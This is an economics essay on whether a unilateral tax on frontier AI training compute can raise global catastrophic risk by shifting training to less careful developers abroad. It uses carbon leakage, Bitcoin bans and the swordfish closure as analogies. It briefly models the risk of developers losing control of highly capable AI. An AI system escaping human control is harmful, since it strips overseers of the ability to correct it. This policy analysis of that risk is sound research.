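# Risk Leakage from a Unilateral Tax on AI Training

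## What is a unilateral AI tax, and what does leakage mean?

A unilateral AI tax is a tax on training the most capable ("frontier") AI models that one country or a small group of countries adopts while others do not. The tax discussed here is meant to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or developers losing control of a system. "Home" is the taxing country and "abroad" is everywhere else.

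When one country taxes an activity, economists expect some of it to move to other countries. They call this leakage and have studied it mostly for carbon taxes. The danger of an AI training run depends partly on who carries it out, so a tax could reduce the total amount of training worldwide and still increase the overall danger.

### Externalities and corrective taxes

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who take no part in it and is not reflected in its price. Suppose a dye works can run up to three batches a day. The first earns its owner $90, the second $60 and the third $30. Each batch also gives off soot that costs the laundry next door $50 in rewashing. Without a tax, the owner runs all three because each is profitable, even though the third earns $30 and does $50 of damage. With a tax of $50 a batch, he runs only the first two, which earn more than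 the damage they do. The neighborhood's net gain, counting the tax revenue, rises from $30 a day to $50.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea to the English economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 used factory smoke as one of his examples. Such a tax is called a Pigouvian tax, after him, or a corrective tax. The ideal rate equals the harm that one more unit of the activity does to outsiders.

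Faivre and Cen list catastrophic risk among AI externalities, with reasoning similar to that for the dye works. A developer that trains a more powerful model keeps the revenue. If the model later contributes to a disaster, the loss falls on everyone alive and on later generations, and the developer's staff and shareholders bear only a tiny part of it. Competition makes the problem worse. In an interview with Gilson (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each company keeps racing because it reasons that the danger will arrive whether or not it slows down, and that it may be safer than its rivals.

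Setting the rate is far harder for AI than for soot. Faivre and Cen call the probability and the expected harm inherently speculative, and rare events are difficult to quantify before they happen. The size of the tax depends heavily on that probability. The US government generally values a statistical life at $10 million when it writes safety rules. Applying that figure to all eight billion people, which is crude, puts the loss of everyone at $80 quadrillion. The corrective tax on a training run would then be $80 billion if the run added a one-in-a-million chance of that outcome, or $80 million if it added a one-in-a-billion chance. Nobody can measure which probability is closer to the truth. Jones's modeling also produces widely varying results. Across 10 million simulations, the best level of spending on reducing AI risk came out at slightly more than 8 percent of GDP, but in about a third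 of them it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending did not help.

### Why computing power is the usual tax base

Developers train a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through a network of numbers and gradually adjusting those numbers to improve the model's predictions. Training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. The usual measure of a training run's size is computing power, or compute, counted in operations (roughly, single additions and multiplications).

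Compute is the usual candidate for the base of an AI training tax because a government cannot measure danger directly, and a model's performance improves predictably as training compute grows. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that officials can quantify compute, detect it, and deny it to particular users, and that the chip supply chain is concentrated. The EU's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10^25 operations. At an arbitrary rate of one dollar per 10^18 operations, the tax on a training run of that size would be $10 million.

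The stage at which the tax applies also matters. Faivre and Cen argue that when production causes irreversible harm, the tax should fall on production. A tax on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes when people use it, would largely miss training.

Compute has known weaknesses as a tax base. There is no agreed way to measure it, and companies do not always disclose or even track how much they used. Some techniques applied late in training add a lot of capability for very little compute. Faivre and Cen also warn that size thresholds encourage firms to restructure to avoid them. For leakage, the most important weakness is that a compute tax charges the same amount for two training runs of equal size, however carefully their developers conduct them.

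### Leakage, for carbon and for AI

Suppose a country taxes carbon dioxide and its steelworks emit 100 tonnes less, while foreign steelworks pick up some of the orders and emit 20 tonnes more. The standard measure is

leakage = increase abroad ÷ decrease at home = 20 ÷ 100 = 20 percent.

World emissions fall by 80 tonnes. With 100 percent leakage the tax would leave world emissions unchanged, and above 100 percent it would raise them, though estimates for carbon are usually well below 100 percent.

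This sum works because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whether it is emitted in Ohio or Gujarat. The gas stays in the air for a very long time, and winds mix it through the whole atmosphere within a year or so. The harm from soot, by contrast, depends on where the soot is emitted. If the dye works moves to an empty valley, the laundry's problem disappears, even if the works burns as much fuel as before.

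AI training resembles soot more than carbon in this respect, except that the harm per unit depends on the developer rather than the neighbors. Suppose a home developer and a foreign developer plan training runs of the same size. The home developer tests its models for dangerous abilities, guards them against theft and is willing to halt a run that goes wrong. The foreign developer does little of this. If the run at home adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and the run abroad adds three in a million, then risk intensity, the expected catastrophic risk per unit of training, is three times as high abroad.

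When the tax takes effect, the home developer cancels one run, its investors move their money to the foreign developer, and the foreign developer adds one run. Total compute is unchanged, so activity leakage, the increase in training abroad divided by the decrease at home, is 100 percent. Risk falls by one in a million at home and rises by three in a million abroad, so risk leakage, the same ratio with risk in place of training, is 300 percent. Because a foreign run is three times as risky as a home run, the tax could raise total risk even if only part of the lost training reappeared abroad.

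The numbers are invented, and different ones could just as easily give the opposite result. If the foreign developer were the more careful one, the same move would make the world safer.

Treating risk as adding up run by run is also a simplification. A commenter on *Data Taxation*, a proposal to slow progress toward artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), contrasted AI training with driving, where a thousand motorists do a thousand times the damage of one. In the commenter's view, the first company to train a new generation of model adds a significant risk, and each company that later trains something similar or weaker adds somewhat less. If that is right, a run that moves abroad matters most when it advances the frontier, and somewhat less when it repeats what others have done.

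### Taxes proposed, taxes in force and their critics

Taxes on AI moved from academic discussion to draft legislation in 2025 and 2026, mostly for reasons that have little to do with catastrophic risk. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026) sorts the options into taxes on data centers, chips, data, AI companies and products, automation, and the general tax system. The aims he lists include raising revenue, making data centers pay for the costs they bring to communities, discouraging layoffs and checking corporate power. None of his 34 headings includes training. Several of the taxes, such as those on chips or data center electricity, would still make training more expensive, and so could move some of it abroad even if no one intended to tax training.

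The bills in Congress fit the pattern:

- Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares. The public would end up with a 50 percent stake, worth an estimated $7 trillion according to LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*.
- Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts, as Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals* describes it. The tax would fall on tokens, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that the money would go to housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care.
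- Senator Ron Wyden wants an excise tax on data centers and an end to some of their tax breaks, as Becker (2026), in *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*, reported in August.

Virginia has gone furthest, with its lawmakers approving what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data center electricity use. Other countries are no clearer about the target. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) describes the proposed levies as vague and meant mainly to make up for lost jobs. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, Gordon and Patel count global security among lawmakers' worries, but complain that people were debating which tax to adopt before anyone had settled what it was for.

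Some proposals address catastrophic risk more directly. Jones suggests a tax on GPUs, the chips used for most AI training, to pay for safety research. *Data Taxation* proposes a tax meant to slow AI development. The second tax would probably cause more leakage, because it has to be large enough to change developers' decisions about training, and a large tax gives them more reason to leave than the small one that could fund research.

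Public finance economists have written little about taxing AI to reduce catastrophic risk. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, treat taxes as a way to raise revenue, and a footnote sets aside taxes that correct externalities, including existential risk. Their advice on compute taxes follows from that choice. Compute is productive capital, and they think taxing capital is wasteful while people remain the main consumers, because a tax on final consumption could raise the money instead. If a government taxes compute anyway, they would exempt AI development, which is the activity a tax on catastrophic risk would target. Their shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (2026), compares a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

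None of this refutes a corrective tax. Korinek and Lockwood themselves accept that taxing a negative externality can make an economy more efficient. The same point can be made in reply to Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, a response to the economist Simon Johnson, who favors considering a compute tax to slow automation. Albrecht judges the tax against benchmarks such as total output and deadweight loss (the value lost when a tax stops a worthwhile trade). But if training endangers outsiders, some of the training that the tax prevents was not worthwhile, though nobody can measure how much. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, would rather not write tax law around outlandish scenarios at all.

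The criticism most relevant to leakage is that the activity will go elsewhere. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that a US compute tax would redirect investment without hindering global AI development. It points to Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as places that already attract or court data centers. This amounts to a claim that activity leakage is close to 100 percent, though ITIF gives no estimate, and a data center built in Brazil may well serve users and never train a frontier model. ITIF is concerned about the loss of American leadership and does not ask whether training would be more dangerous in its new location.

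OpenAI has warned, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), that regulation will drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight. The warning is about rules, not taxes, and the rules would bind OpenAI itself. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls the picture of Chinese AI as a lawless "wild west" largely a myth.

One way to limit relocation is to tax AI where people use it. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a token tax at the point of sale, which a company would owe wherever it hosts its model. But the tax is meant to address economic damage from AI, which they contrast with the risks from growing capabilities. It would affect training only indirectly, by reducing sales.

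Faivre and Cen write that, unless governments coordinate, data center taxes may lead mobile firms to train and run their models in another state or country. The damage they describe is to the taxing country's investment, innovation and competitive position. They note that a gallon of water does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one, so a uniform tax on water would misprice it, but they do not ask whether the harm from a training run also changes when it moves abroad.

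## When does moving AI training raise total risk?

A tax that drives some training abroad raises total risk when the extra training there adds more risk than the reduction in training at home removes. If developers are as careful as before, the outcome depends on how much of the lost training reappears abroad and how much more dangerous a unit of training is there than at home.

### The break-even condition

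Let A_H be the amount of frontier training at home and A_F the amount abroad, both in units of computing power. Let ρ_H and ρ_F be the risk intensities at home and abroad. If risks simply add up, total risk is

R = ρ_H·A_H + ρ_F·A_F

Suppose the tax lowers home training by D units and raises foreign training by I units, while the two intensities stay the same. Risk at home falls by ρ_H·D and risk abroad rises by ρ_F·I. Risk leakage is the rise divided by the fall:

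L_R = (ρ_F·I) ÷ (ρ_H·D) = (ρ_F ÷ ρ_H) × (I ÷ D) = k·L_A

Here k is the intensity ratio, ρ_F/ρ_H, and L_A is activity leakage, I/D. Total risk goes up when L_R exceeds 100 percent, and that happens when

L_A > 1/k

| Intensity ratio k | Activity leakage above which the tax raises total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 percent |
| 2 | 50 percent |
| 3 | 33 percent |
| 5 | 20 percent |
| 10 | 10 percent |

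With k = 1, the tax raises total risk only if foreign developers add more training than home developers give up, as with a carbon tax. With k = 3, it raises total risk once foreign developers add more than a third of what home developers give up. If they add between a third and all of it, the world does less frontier training but faces more risk, so a government that tracked only total compute would count the tax as a success.

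As k rises, the break-even point falls quickly at first and then slowly. Raising k from 1 to 2 lowers it by 50 points, while raising k from 5 to 10 lowers it by only 10. If foreign developers are slightly less careful than home developers, we need good estimates of both k and L_A to tell whether moving training raises total risk. If they are ten times as dangerous, even a small shift of training abroad is enough to raise it.

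The condition does not include the size of the tax. If activity leakage is 40 percent at every tax rate and k is 3, any tax raises total risk and a higher tax raises it more, so the government cannot fix the problem by raising the rate. The condition also does not include the taxing country's share of world training, though that share may well affect how much training moves.

D and I are changes relative to what would have happened without the tax. Foreign training is growing anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would count that growth as leakage. In *Spillover Effects of Environmental Regulation for Sea Turtle Protection*, Chan and Pan studied whether foreign fleets fished more because the United States closed Hawaii's swordfish fishery to protect turtles. Foreign catches were already rising before the closure, so Chan and Pan estimated the trend from those earlier years and studied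 how far later catches departed from it.

### A worked example

Suppose home developers do 1,000 units of training with a risk intensity of 1, and foreign developers do 300 units with an intensity of 3. Home training adds 1,000 units of risk and foreign training adds 900, for a total of 1,900. If one unit of risk is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the total is about a 0.19 percent chance. The home country then introduces its tax.

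| | Before the tax | After the tax | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home training | 1,000 | 900 | −100 |
| Foreign training | 300 | 340 | +40 |
| Total training | 1,300 | 1,240 | −60 |
| Home risk (intensity 1) | 1,000 | 900 | −100 |
| Foreign risk (intensity 3) | 900 | 1,020 | +120 |
| Total risk | 1,900 | 1,920 | +20 |

Activity leakage is 40 ÷ 100, or 40 percent, and risk leakage is 120 ÷ 100, or 120 percent. Worldwide, training falls by almost 5 percent but risk rises by about 1 percent. If no training had moved, the tax would have cut total risk to 1,800, a fall of about 5 percent. That is the most this tax could have achieved, because nearly half of the risk was already abroad.

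The extra 120 units of risk abroad have two sources. Chan and Pan separate them for turtles by adding and subtracting the same term, and the step works equally well here:

ρ_F·I = ρ_H·I + (ρ_F − ρ_H)·I
120 = 40 + 80

Displacement alone accounts for 40 of the 120, because the extra foreign training would carry that much risk even if foreign developers were as careful as home developers. The other 80 arises because they are less careful.

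Total risk rises even though training falls. At the home country's level of care, 60 fewer units of training would mean 60 fewer units of risk, but the difference in care adds 80, for a net rise of 20. If every unit lost at home reappeared abroad, total training would stay the same and the whole change in risk would come from the difference in care. Chan and Pan found that swordfish came close to this case, with nearly one-for-one displacement.

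### Which runs move

The foreign intensity of 3 is an average over the 300 units of training that foreign developers were already doing. The tax's effect on total risk depends on the intensity of the 40 units it adds abroad and of the 100 units that developers cancel at home. Economists call the risk that the next unit adds the marginal intensity. The k in the formula should therefore be the marginal intensity abroad divided by the marginal intensity at home.

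The example changes a good deal with the intensity of the 40 extra units:

| Intensity of the extra foreign training | Rise in risk abroad | Total risk after the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1,840 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 1,860 |
| 2.5 | 100 | 1,900 |
| 3 | 120 | 1,920 |
| 6 | 240 | 2,040 |

The intensity of the cancelled home runs matters just as much. If it were 2, twice the home average, the tax would remove 200 units of risk at home, and total risk would fall to 1,820 even with foreign intensity at 3. A tax that mostly stops the most reckless home developers can therefore reduce total risk even when the averages predict an increase. If it mostly stops careful developers, perhaps because they spend more on each run and have thinner margins, the result can be worse than the averages predict.

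The marginal intensity abroad may be lower than the average because the extra training may come from firms that move their runs there, rather than from foreign developers. A mobile firm of the kind Faivre and Cen describe can rent a data center in another country and bring its own staff, tests and security rules. The local government might supervise it less, and the foreign facility might be easier to steal from, but the firm's risk intensity may still stay close to 1. In that case, moving the run does little harm.

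When foreign developers do take on the displaced training, the effect on total risk depends on which ones do. Research on cryptocurrency mining, in which computers around the world compete for newly issued coins, shows how much the destination can matter. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study by Sang and colleagues, which compared two outcomes of a ban in China that differed only in where the displaced mining went. If it spread over other countries in proportion to the mining they already did, global emissions from mining would fall by 0.2 percent. If it went wherever energy prices and shipping made it most profitable, emissions would rise by 4.4 percent.

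Ibañez and colleagues prefer the proportional method because miners' current locations reflect many considerations that a model leaves out. They add that mining machines last only two to five years, so the cost of shipping old ones soon stops mattering. This reasoning applies fairly well to AI, since developers also replace their chips every few years. But there are far fewer frontier developers than miners, so one well-funded company could take up most of the lost training, and it might be much more or much less careful than the foreign average.

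The effect also depends on where the lost activity came from, which an average for a whole country such as China doesn't show. In Ibañez and colleagues' model of Bitcoin, a mining ban in the Chinese region of Xinjiang would cut annual emissions by 3.1 million tonnes, while a ban in Sichuan, which has a greener grid, would add 1.7 million.

Developers also differ in how much capability they get from each unit of compute. Suppose a foreign developer creates three times as much risk as the home developer for each step in capability, but gets only half as much capability from each unit of compute. Its risk per unit of compute is then 1.5 times the home developer's. A careless developer can add less risk per unit of compute than its carelessness suggests if it is also bad at training models, at least until it improves.

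Finally, the same amount of compute may be nearly harmless far behind the frontier but very dangerous at it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the climb from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of that climb, which takes only about 3 of the 18 months of a full-speed race. On that assumption, extra compute that moves a lagging developer from the bottom of the climb to the middle adds much less risk than extra compute that moves a developer from the middle to the top. An average of the risk per unit of compute across both kinds of foreign training would be too high for the laggard and too low for the developer near the top.

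### When the risks are large

Adding risks together is a shortcut that works when they are small. If each developer has its own independent chance r_i of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is

R = 1 − (1 − r_1)(1 − r_2)...(1 − r_n)

or R = 1 − Π(1 − r_i) for short. In the worked example the chances are 0.1 percent at home and 0.09 percent abroad. Adding them gives 0.19 percent and the exact formula gives 0.1899 percent, so the shortcut does no harm.

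Risk leakage measured in percentage points can mislead when the risks are large. Suppose home developers have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and foreign developers a 60 percent chance. A tax lowers the home figure to 18 percent and raises the foreign one to 61 percent. Leakage is only 50 percent, which suggests that the tax reduced total risk. But total risk rose slightly, from 68 percent (1 − 0.8 × 0.4) to 68.02 percent (1 − 0.82 × 0.39).

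A percentage point of home risk affects total risk only in the 40 percent of cases where foreign developers do not cause a catastrophe. A point of foreign risk affects it in the 80 percent of cases where home developers do not cause one. For small changes, the break-even leakage is therefore 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 50 percent, meaning the tax lowers total risk only if foreign risk rises by less than half as many points as home risk falls. Whenever foreign developers are the riskier group, the break-even is below 100 percent.

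Gan avoids the problem by using hazards (rates of danger per month) instead of probabilities. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard H of 0.12 and, from the formula P = 1 − e^(−H), a probability of about 11 percent. Independent hazards add exactly, however large they are. If ρ measures hazard per unit of training, L_R = k·L_A is also exact. In the example with 20 and 60 percent, leakage measured this way is slightly above 100 percent, which correctly indicates that total risk rises.

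Independence is a strong assumption, because home and foreign developers use similar methods and a safety technique that fails in one place could fail everywhere. In the extreme case, any flaw that causes a catastrophe where the risk is lower would also cause one where it is higher, so total risk would equal the larger of the two risks. If the foreign risk is larger, making home developers safer does not reduce total risk, and any increase abroad raises it by the full amount. Shared weaknesses therefore strengthen the case against a unilateral tax when foreign developers are less careful.

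### When only the winner matters

Some researchers think that most of the danger comes from whoever gets to the most powerful AI first. In the race model that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes it, several competitors choose how much to spend on safety, the one with the highest score wins, and the winner's safety level alone sets the chance of disaster. Total risk is then

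R = Σ q_i·r_i

where q_i is the chance that developer i wins and r_i is the chance of catastrophe if it does. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, work with both this formula and the one for independent risks, and some of their results hold under only one of them.

One developer always wins in this model, so any chance of winning that home developers lose goes to others. This is like activity leakage of 100 percent, measured in chances of winning instead of units of training, so the tax raises risk whenever k is above 1.

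Suppose a home winner would have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a foreign winner a 15 percent chance. If the tax lowers home's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.7, total risk changes as follows:

before: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 4% + 3% = 7%
after: 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% = 3.5% + 4.5% = 8%

Home's part of total risk falls by half a point and the foreign part rises by one and a half, so risk leakage is 300 percent, equal to the ratio of 15 to 5. More generally, total risk rises by the difference between the two risk levels (10 points here) times the chance of winning that shifts from home to the foreign side (0.1 here).

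In this model, the tax can raise total risk even if no training moves abroad. Assume that each side's chance of winning equals its share of world training. With the amounts in the worked example, home starts with 1,000 of 1,300 units, which gives it a 77 percent chance, and total risk is 7.3 percent. If the tax cuts home training to 900 units and foreign training stays at 300, home's chance drops to 75 percent and risk rises to 7.5 percent. With 40 percent activity leakage, risk rises to 7.7 percent. Under simple addition, by contrast, a tax with no activity leakage cut risk by about 5 percent.

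How much a tax changes the chance of winning depends on how close the race is and how much luck matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a contest between a frontrunner and a laggard in which pausing lowers a country's chance of winning against a rival that keeps going. As uncertainty shrinks toward zero, any lead in capability becomes a sure win. When luck matters little, a moderate tax would therefore hardly change who wins if the home country is far ahead, but it could decide the race if the two sides are nearly level.

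The real world probably mixes independent and winner-only risks. A released model that helps someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if its developer came third, and several such models are more dangerous than one, so the formula for independent risks fits this case. Losing control of the first system far more capable than people is closer to the winner-only case. The winner might also be able to stop everyone else from building anything dangerous, in which case a careless rival would matter only until the race ended.

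### The date of arrival

The winner-only formula leaves out several things, including catastrophes before the race ends and catastrophes that losers cause afterwards. Its most serious omission is the date the race ends. It therefore doesn't count delay as a benefit of a tax, although gaining time for safety research is one of the main reasons to slow AI down.

Gan estimates how much one more month of delay reduces the risk of catastrophe. In a scenario where a full-speed race has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the month lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083, from 1.39 to about 1.30, and the chance of catastrophe to about 73 percent. In a milder scenario where the chance starts at 25 percent, a month of delay lowers the hazard by 0.017. Both reductions are about 6 percent of the original hazard.

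As a rough check, suppose a month of delay cuts the risk by 6 percent whichever side wins. Bringing the risk back from 8 percent to 7 then means cutting it by one eighth, which takes a little over two months of delay.

A tax strong enough to move home's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.7 might well cause that much delay. Gan's model includes a contest for commercial leadership in which a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning by 2.5. At that rate, going from 0.8 to 0.7 corresponds to losing about seven months of head start. If home developers were more than seven months ahead, they would still finish first, but seven months later than without the tax, and the delay would more than outweigh the worse odds. If a rival were one month behind, the race would end only one month later and the tax would still raise risk.

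These are illustrations. Gan's starting figures for the catastrophe scenario come from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and the contest is over profits rather than who finishes first. A month of delay helps in the model only because safety research keeps progressing. Without that progress, Gan finds that delay adds risk at every speed, since people spend longer living with dangerous systems.

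In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) offer another model of risk that includes time. They study two firms but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In the model, safety advances at a steady rate, and the danger at any moment depends on how far the leading developer is ahead of safety. There is no risk if the leader is level with safety or behind it. The trailing developer adds no danger of its own, so its marginal intensity is zero until it takes the lead.

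In an invented example, the home developer's capability starts at 10, the foreign developer's at 7 and safety at 6. Each month safety gains 0.5, the home developer 1 and the foreign developer 0.9. These speeds are fixed in advance, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let the firms choose theirs. After ten months without a tax, the frontier (the leading developer's capability) is at 20 and safety is at 11, a gap of 9. If a tax slows the home developer to 0.6 a month, both developers are at 16 after ten months and the gap is 5. The foreign developer leads from then on, but the gap stays smaller than it would be without the tax. Since danger in this model depends only on the gap, the tax lowers risk throughout.

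Fudenberg and Koh do not allow for differences in how careful developers are. Suppose danger is proportional to the gap but three times as high when the foreign developer leads. The tax still lowers risk for the first ten months. Then the danger jumps, and in less than three months the added risk cancels the earlier reduction. The tax therefore lowers total risk only if the dangerous period ends before then.

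Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combines these elements in a model of a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's does at full speed. Either country can cause a catastrophe until one of them reaches the end of the climb, which ends the danger. When both race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent, of which the leader accounts for 67 points and the follower for 13. Gan then restrains the leader in various ways while the follower keeps racing. The last column below shows risk leakage, calculated from Gan's rounded figures.

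| Policy in the leading country | Leader's part | Follower's part | Total | Risk leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full-speed race) | 67% | 13% | 80% | |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 49% | 47% | 97% | about 190% |
| Research must use older models | 51% | 36% | 87% | about 145% |
| Research limited to 0.85% of compute | 13% | 59% | 72% | about 85% |
| Research limited to 2.5% of compute | 24% | 33% | 57% | about 45% |
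| Research at 5%, safety raised to 25% | 11% | 31% | 41% | about 30% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% | slightly negative |

The leakage from these policies comes entirely from timing. None of them pushes compute abroad, because Gan fixes the follower's own research effort in advance. The risk ceiling and the rule about older models slow the leader mostly when capability and danger are highest. The follower then has time to catch up and spends longer at the most dangerous levels. Both rules look helpful if only the leader is considered. With no follower, the ceiling lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent.

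A tax on training compute would probably act more like a limit on research, since it raises the cost of training at every stage. In Gan's model, such limits cut total risk even with leakage as high as 85 percent. But a fixed tax per operation becomes a larger share of training costs as chips get cheaper, so it might have its largest effect late in the race, when slowing the leader does the most harm. Any training that moved abroad because of the tax would add to the leakage in the table.

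The results also depend on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when the first country finishes its climb. If each country instead stays dangerous until it finishes its own climb, a full-speed race ends in catastrophe 99 percent of the time. The rule about older models then lowers total risk from 99 to 97 percent, whereas under Gan's assumption it raised the risk from 80 to 87 percent. The 5 percent limit on research, together with more safety work, lowers the risk to 86 percent rather than 41, because the follower continues its climb after the leader finishes.

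## Has leakage above 100 percent been found for other harms?

Some models of carbon policy produce leakage above 100 percent, but measured rates are far lower. When Hawaii's swordfish fishery was closed from 2001 to 2004, foreign boats may have hooked more additional sea turtles than the closure saved. This is the closest real case to a unilateral AI tax because fishing fleets differ in how many turtles they hook per tonne of swordfish, much as AI developers differ in how careful they are.

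### How a carbon model reaches 130 percent

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialized countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions first. Babiker (2005), in *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, used a model of the world economy to estimate how much of their energy-intensive industry would move elsewhere as a result. Leakage reached 130 percent in one version. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), a review of climate research for governments, gives the model's full range as 25 to 130 percent and attributes the high figures to identical products, strategic behavior by firms and increasing returns to scale.

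Trade models often treat German and Korean steel as somewhat different goods, so if German steel becomes more expensive, buyers move only some of their orders. If the steel is identical, they buy whichever is cheaper, and a small difference in cost can move a lot of production.

Strategic behavior comes in when only a few firms supply the market. In a textbook model, firms sell an identical product, each has a constant cost per tonne, and the price falls in a straight line as total sales grow. If home firms cut their output by D tonnes, f foreign firms together raise theirs by

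I = D × f ÷ (f + 1)

One foreign firm replaces half of the lost steel, and four replace 80 percent of it. Foreign firms don't replace all of it because each extra tonne lowers the price of everything they already sell.

Leakage measured in steel therefore stays below 100 percent in this model, but leakage measured in carbon can exceed it. With four foreign firms, steel leakage is 80 percent. If those firms emit 1.5 times as much carbon per tonne of steel as the home firms do, carbon leakage is 1.5 × 80, or 120 percent. The formula is the same as the one for risk leakage, k·L_A, with steel in place of training and carbon in place of risk. *The impact of climate legislation on trade-related carbon emissions, 1997–2017* (Eskander and Fankhauser, 2021) reviews earlier work in which leakage is higher if the regulated firms were already the cleaner ones.

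Increasing returns to scale mean that a plant's cost per tonne falls as it produces more. Suppose a home steel plant and a foreign one each have fixed costs of $100 million a year, other costs of $400 a tonne, and sales of a million tonnes a year. Each spends $500 a tonne. If a carbon tax moves orders for 200,000 tonnes abroad, the home plant's cost rises to $525 a tonne and the foreign plant's falls to $483, before counting the tax itself. That $42 gap moves more orders abroad. Eventually the home plant may close, and the foreign plant may become cheap enough to sell more steel than both plants sold before.

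The IPCC considered such high rates unlikely in practice. The energy-intensive industries that compete internationally produce only 15 to 20 percent of industrialized countries' carbon dioxide emissions. A carbon price also reduces emissions from power stations, homes and services, which mostly stay where they are. If a fifth of the total cut came from industries with leakage of 130 percent and the rest had none, leakage for the whole policy would be 26 percent. Governments tend to exempt or protect the industries most likely to leave. Transport costs, differences between products and buyers' limited information also favor local producers.

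In two other models that the IPCC reviewed, leakage from Kyoto was about 11 percent. In a detailed model of the cement industry, a carbon price of about $50 a tonne moved 29 percent of the lost production abroad, and the share rose with the price. If AI training behaves like cement, activity leakage will rise with the tax rate, and a tax that lowers total risk at a low rate could raise it at a high rate.

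### Measured carbon leakage

Carbon prices have been low and have had many exemptions, so their effect on trade is hard to detect. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, used energy prices instead. Taxes explain much of the difference in energy prices between countries, and a higher energy price affects a factory much as a carbon price would. The paper compared 21 sectors in 38 countries from 2005 to 2015, removing any change that affected a whole country or a whole sector in a given year.

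A 10 percent rise in a sector's energy price went with a fall of about 5 percent in its emissions and about 3 percent in the carbon contained in its exports. The carbon contained in imports hardly changed. Misch and Wingender then assumed that foreign producers replace the lost exports, and calculated

leakage = (fall in carbon exports + rise in carbon imports) ÷ fall in home emissions

In the United States, a 10 percent rise in energy prices lowers domestic emissions by about 145 million tonnes, lowers carbon exports by 8.3 million tonnes and raises carbon imports by 1.6 million tonnes. The two trade changes add up to 9.9 million tonnes, so leakage is about 7 percent. It is 14 percent for China and 15 percent for the 14 older EU members and Britain combined. The average across countries is 25 percent. Small countries that trade a lot have the highest rates, and the highest statistically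 reliable estimate is 44 percent, for Luxembourg.

These figures may be too low for large economies because they leave out the effect on world fuel prices. When a big country burns less oil, oil gets cheaper and other countries burn more of it. The calculation also holds the carbon content of foreign consumption constant. This in effect assumes that foreign goods are as clean as the exports they replace, so it leaves out part of what k measures. Misch and Wingender add that the rates describe small price changes and that large ones may have different effects. Cleaner technology developed at home may also lower leakage by spreading abroad and reducing emissions there.

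Eskander and Fankhauser studied laws rather than prices. Using 1,056 climate laws in 98 countries between 1997 and 2017, they estimated how each new law affected the gap between the carbon a country consumes and the carbon it emits. If laws drove production abroad, that gap would widen. It did not change significantly in the first three years after a law passed. After that it narrowed by 0.07 to 0.22 percent per law, and only in rich countries.

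An effect that small could easily be noise, so the safer reading is that they found no leakage. They also counted weak laws the same as strict ones, and many of the laws subsidized renewable energy or set long-term targets, which gave factories little reason to leave. Their measure excludes extra emissions from goods that foreigners make for themselves, which is where cheaper oil would increase emissions.

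None of these measurements is close to 100 percent. They are good evidence about moderate policies with many exemptions, but much weaker evidence about a large tax on a single mobile industry.

### The swordfish closure

Longline boats fish with baited hooks on a floating line that can be a hundred kilometers long. The shallow lines they set for swordfish also hook sea turtles, some of them endangered. After a federal court ordered action to protect the turtles, US regulators closed Hawaii's swordfish fishery in April 2001. The fishery's catch fell from about 3,050 tonnes a year in 1997–2000 to about 250 in 2001–2004. It reopened in April 2004 with new hooks, fish instead of squid as bait, annual limits on fishing and on turtles hooked, and an observer on every boat.

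Chan and Pan estimated the trend in the foreign catch in the North and Central Pacific by fitting a straight line to the years 1991 to 2000. The line rises by about 617 tonnes a year. Between 1991 and 2012, the foreign catch was 1.01 tonnes higher relative to that line for each tonne by which the US catch was lower.

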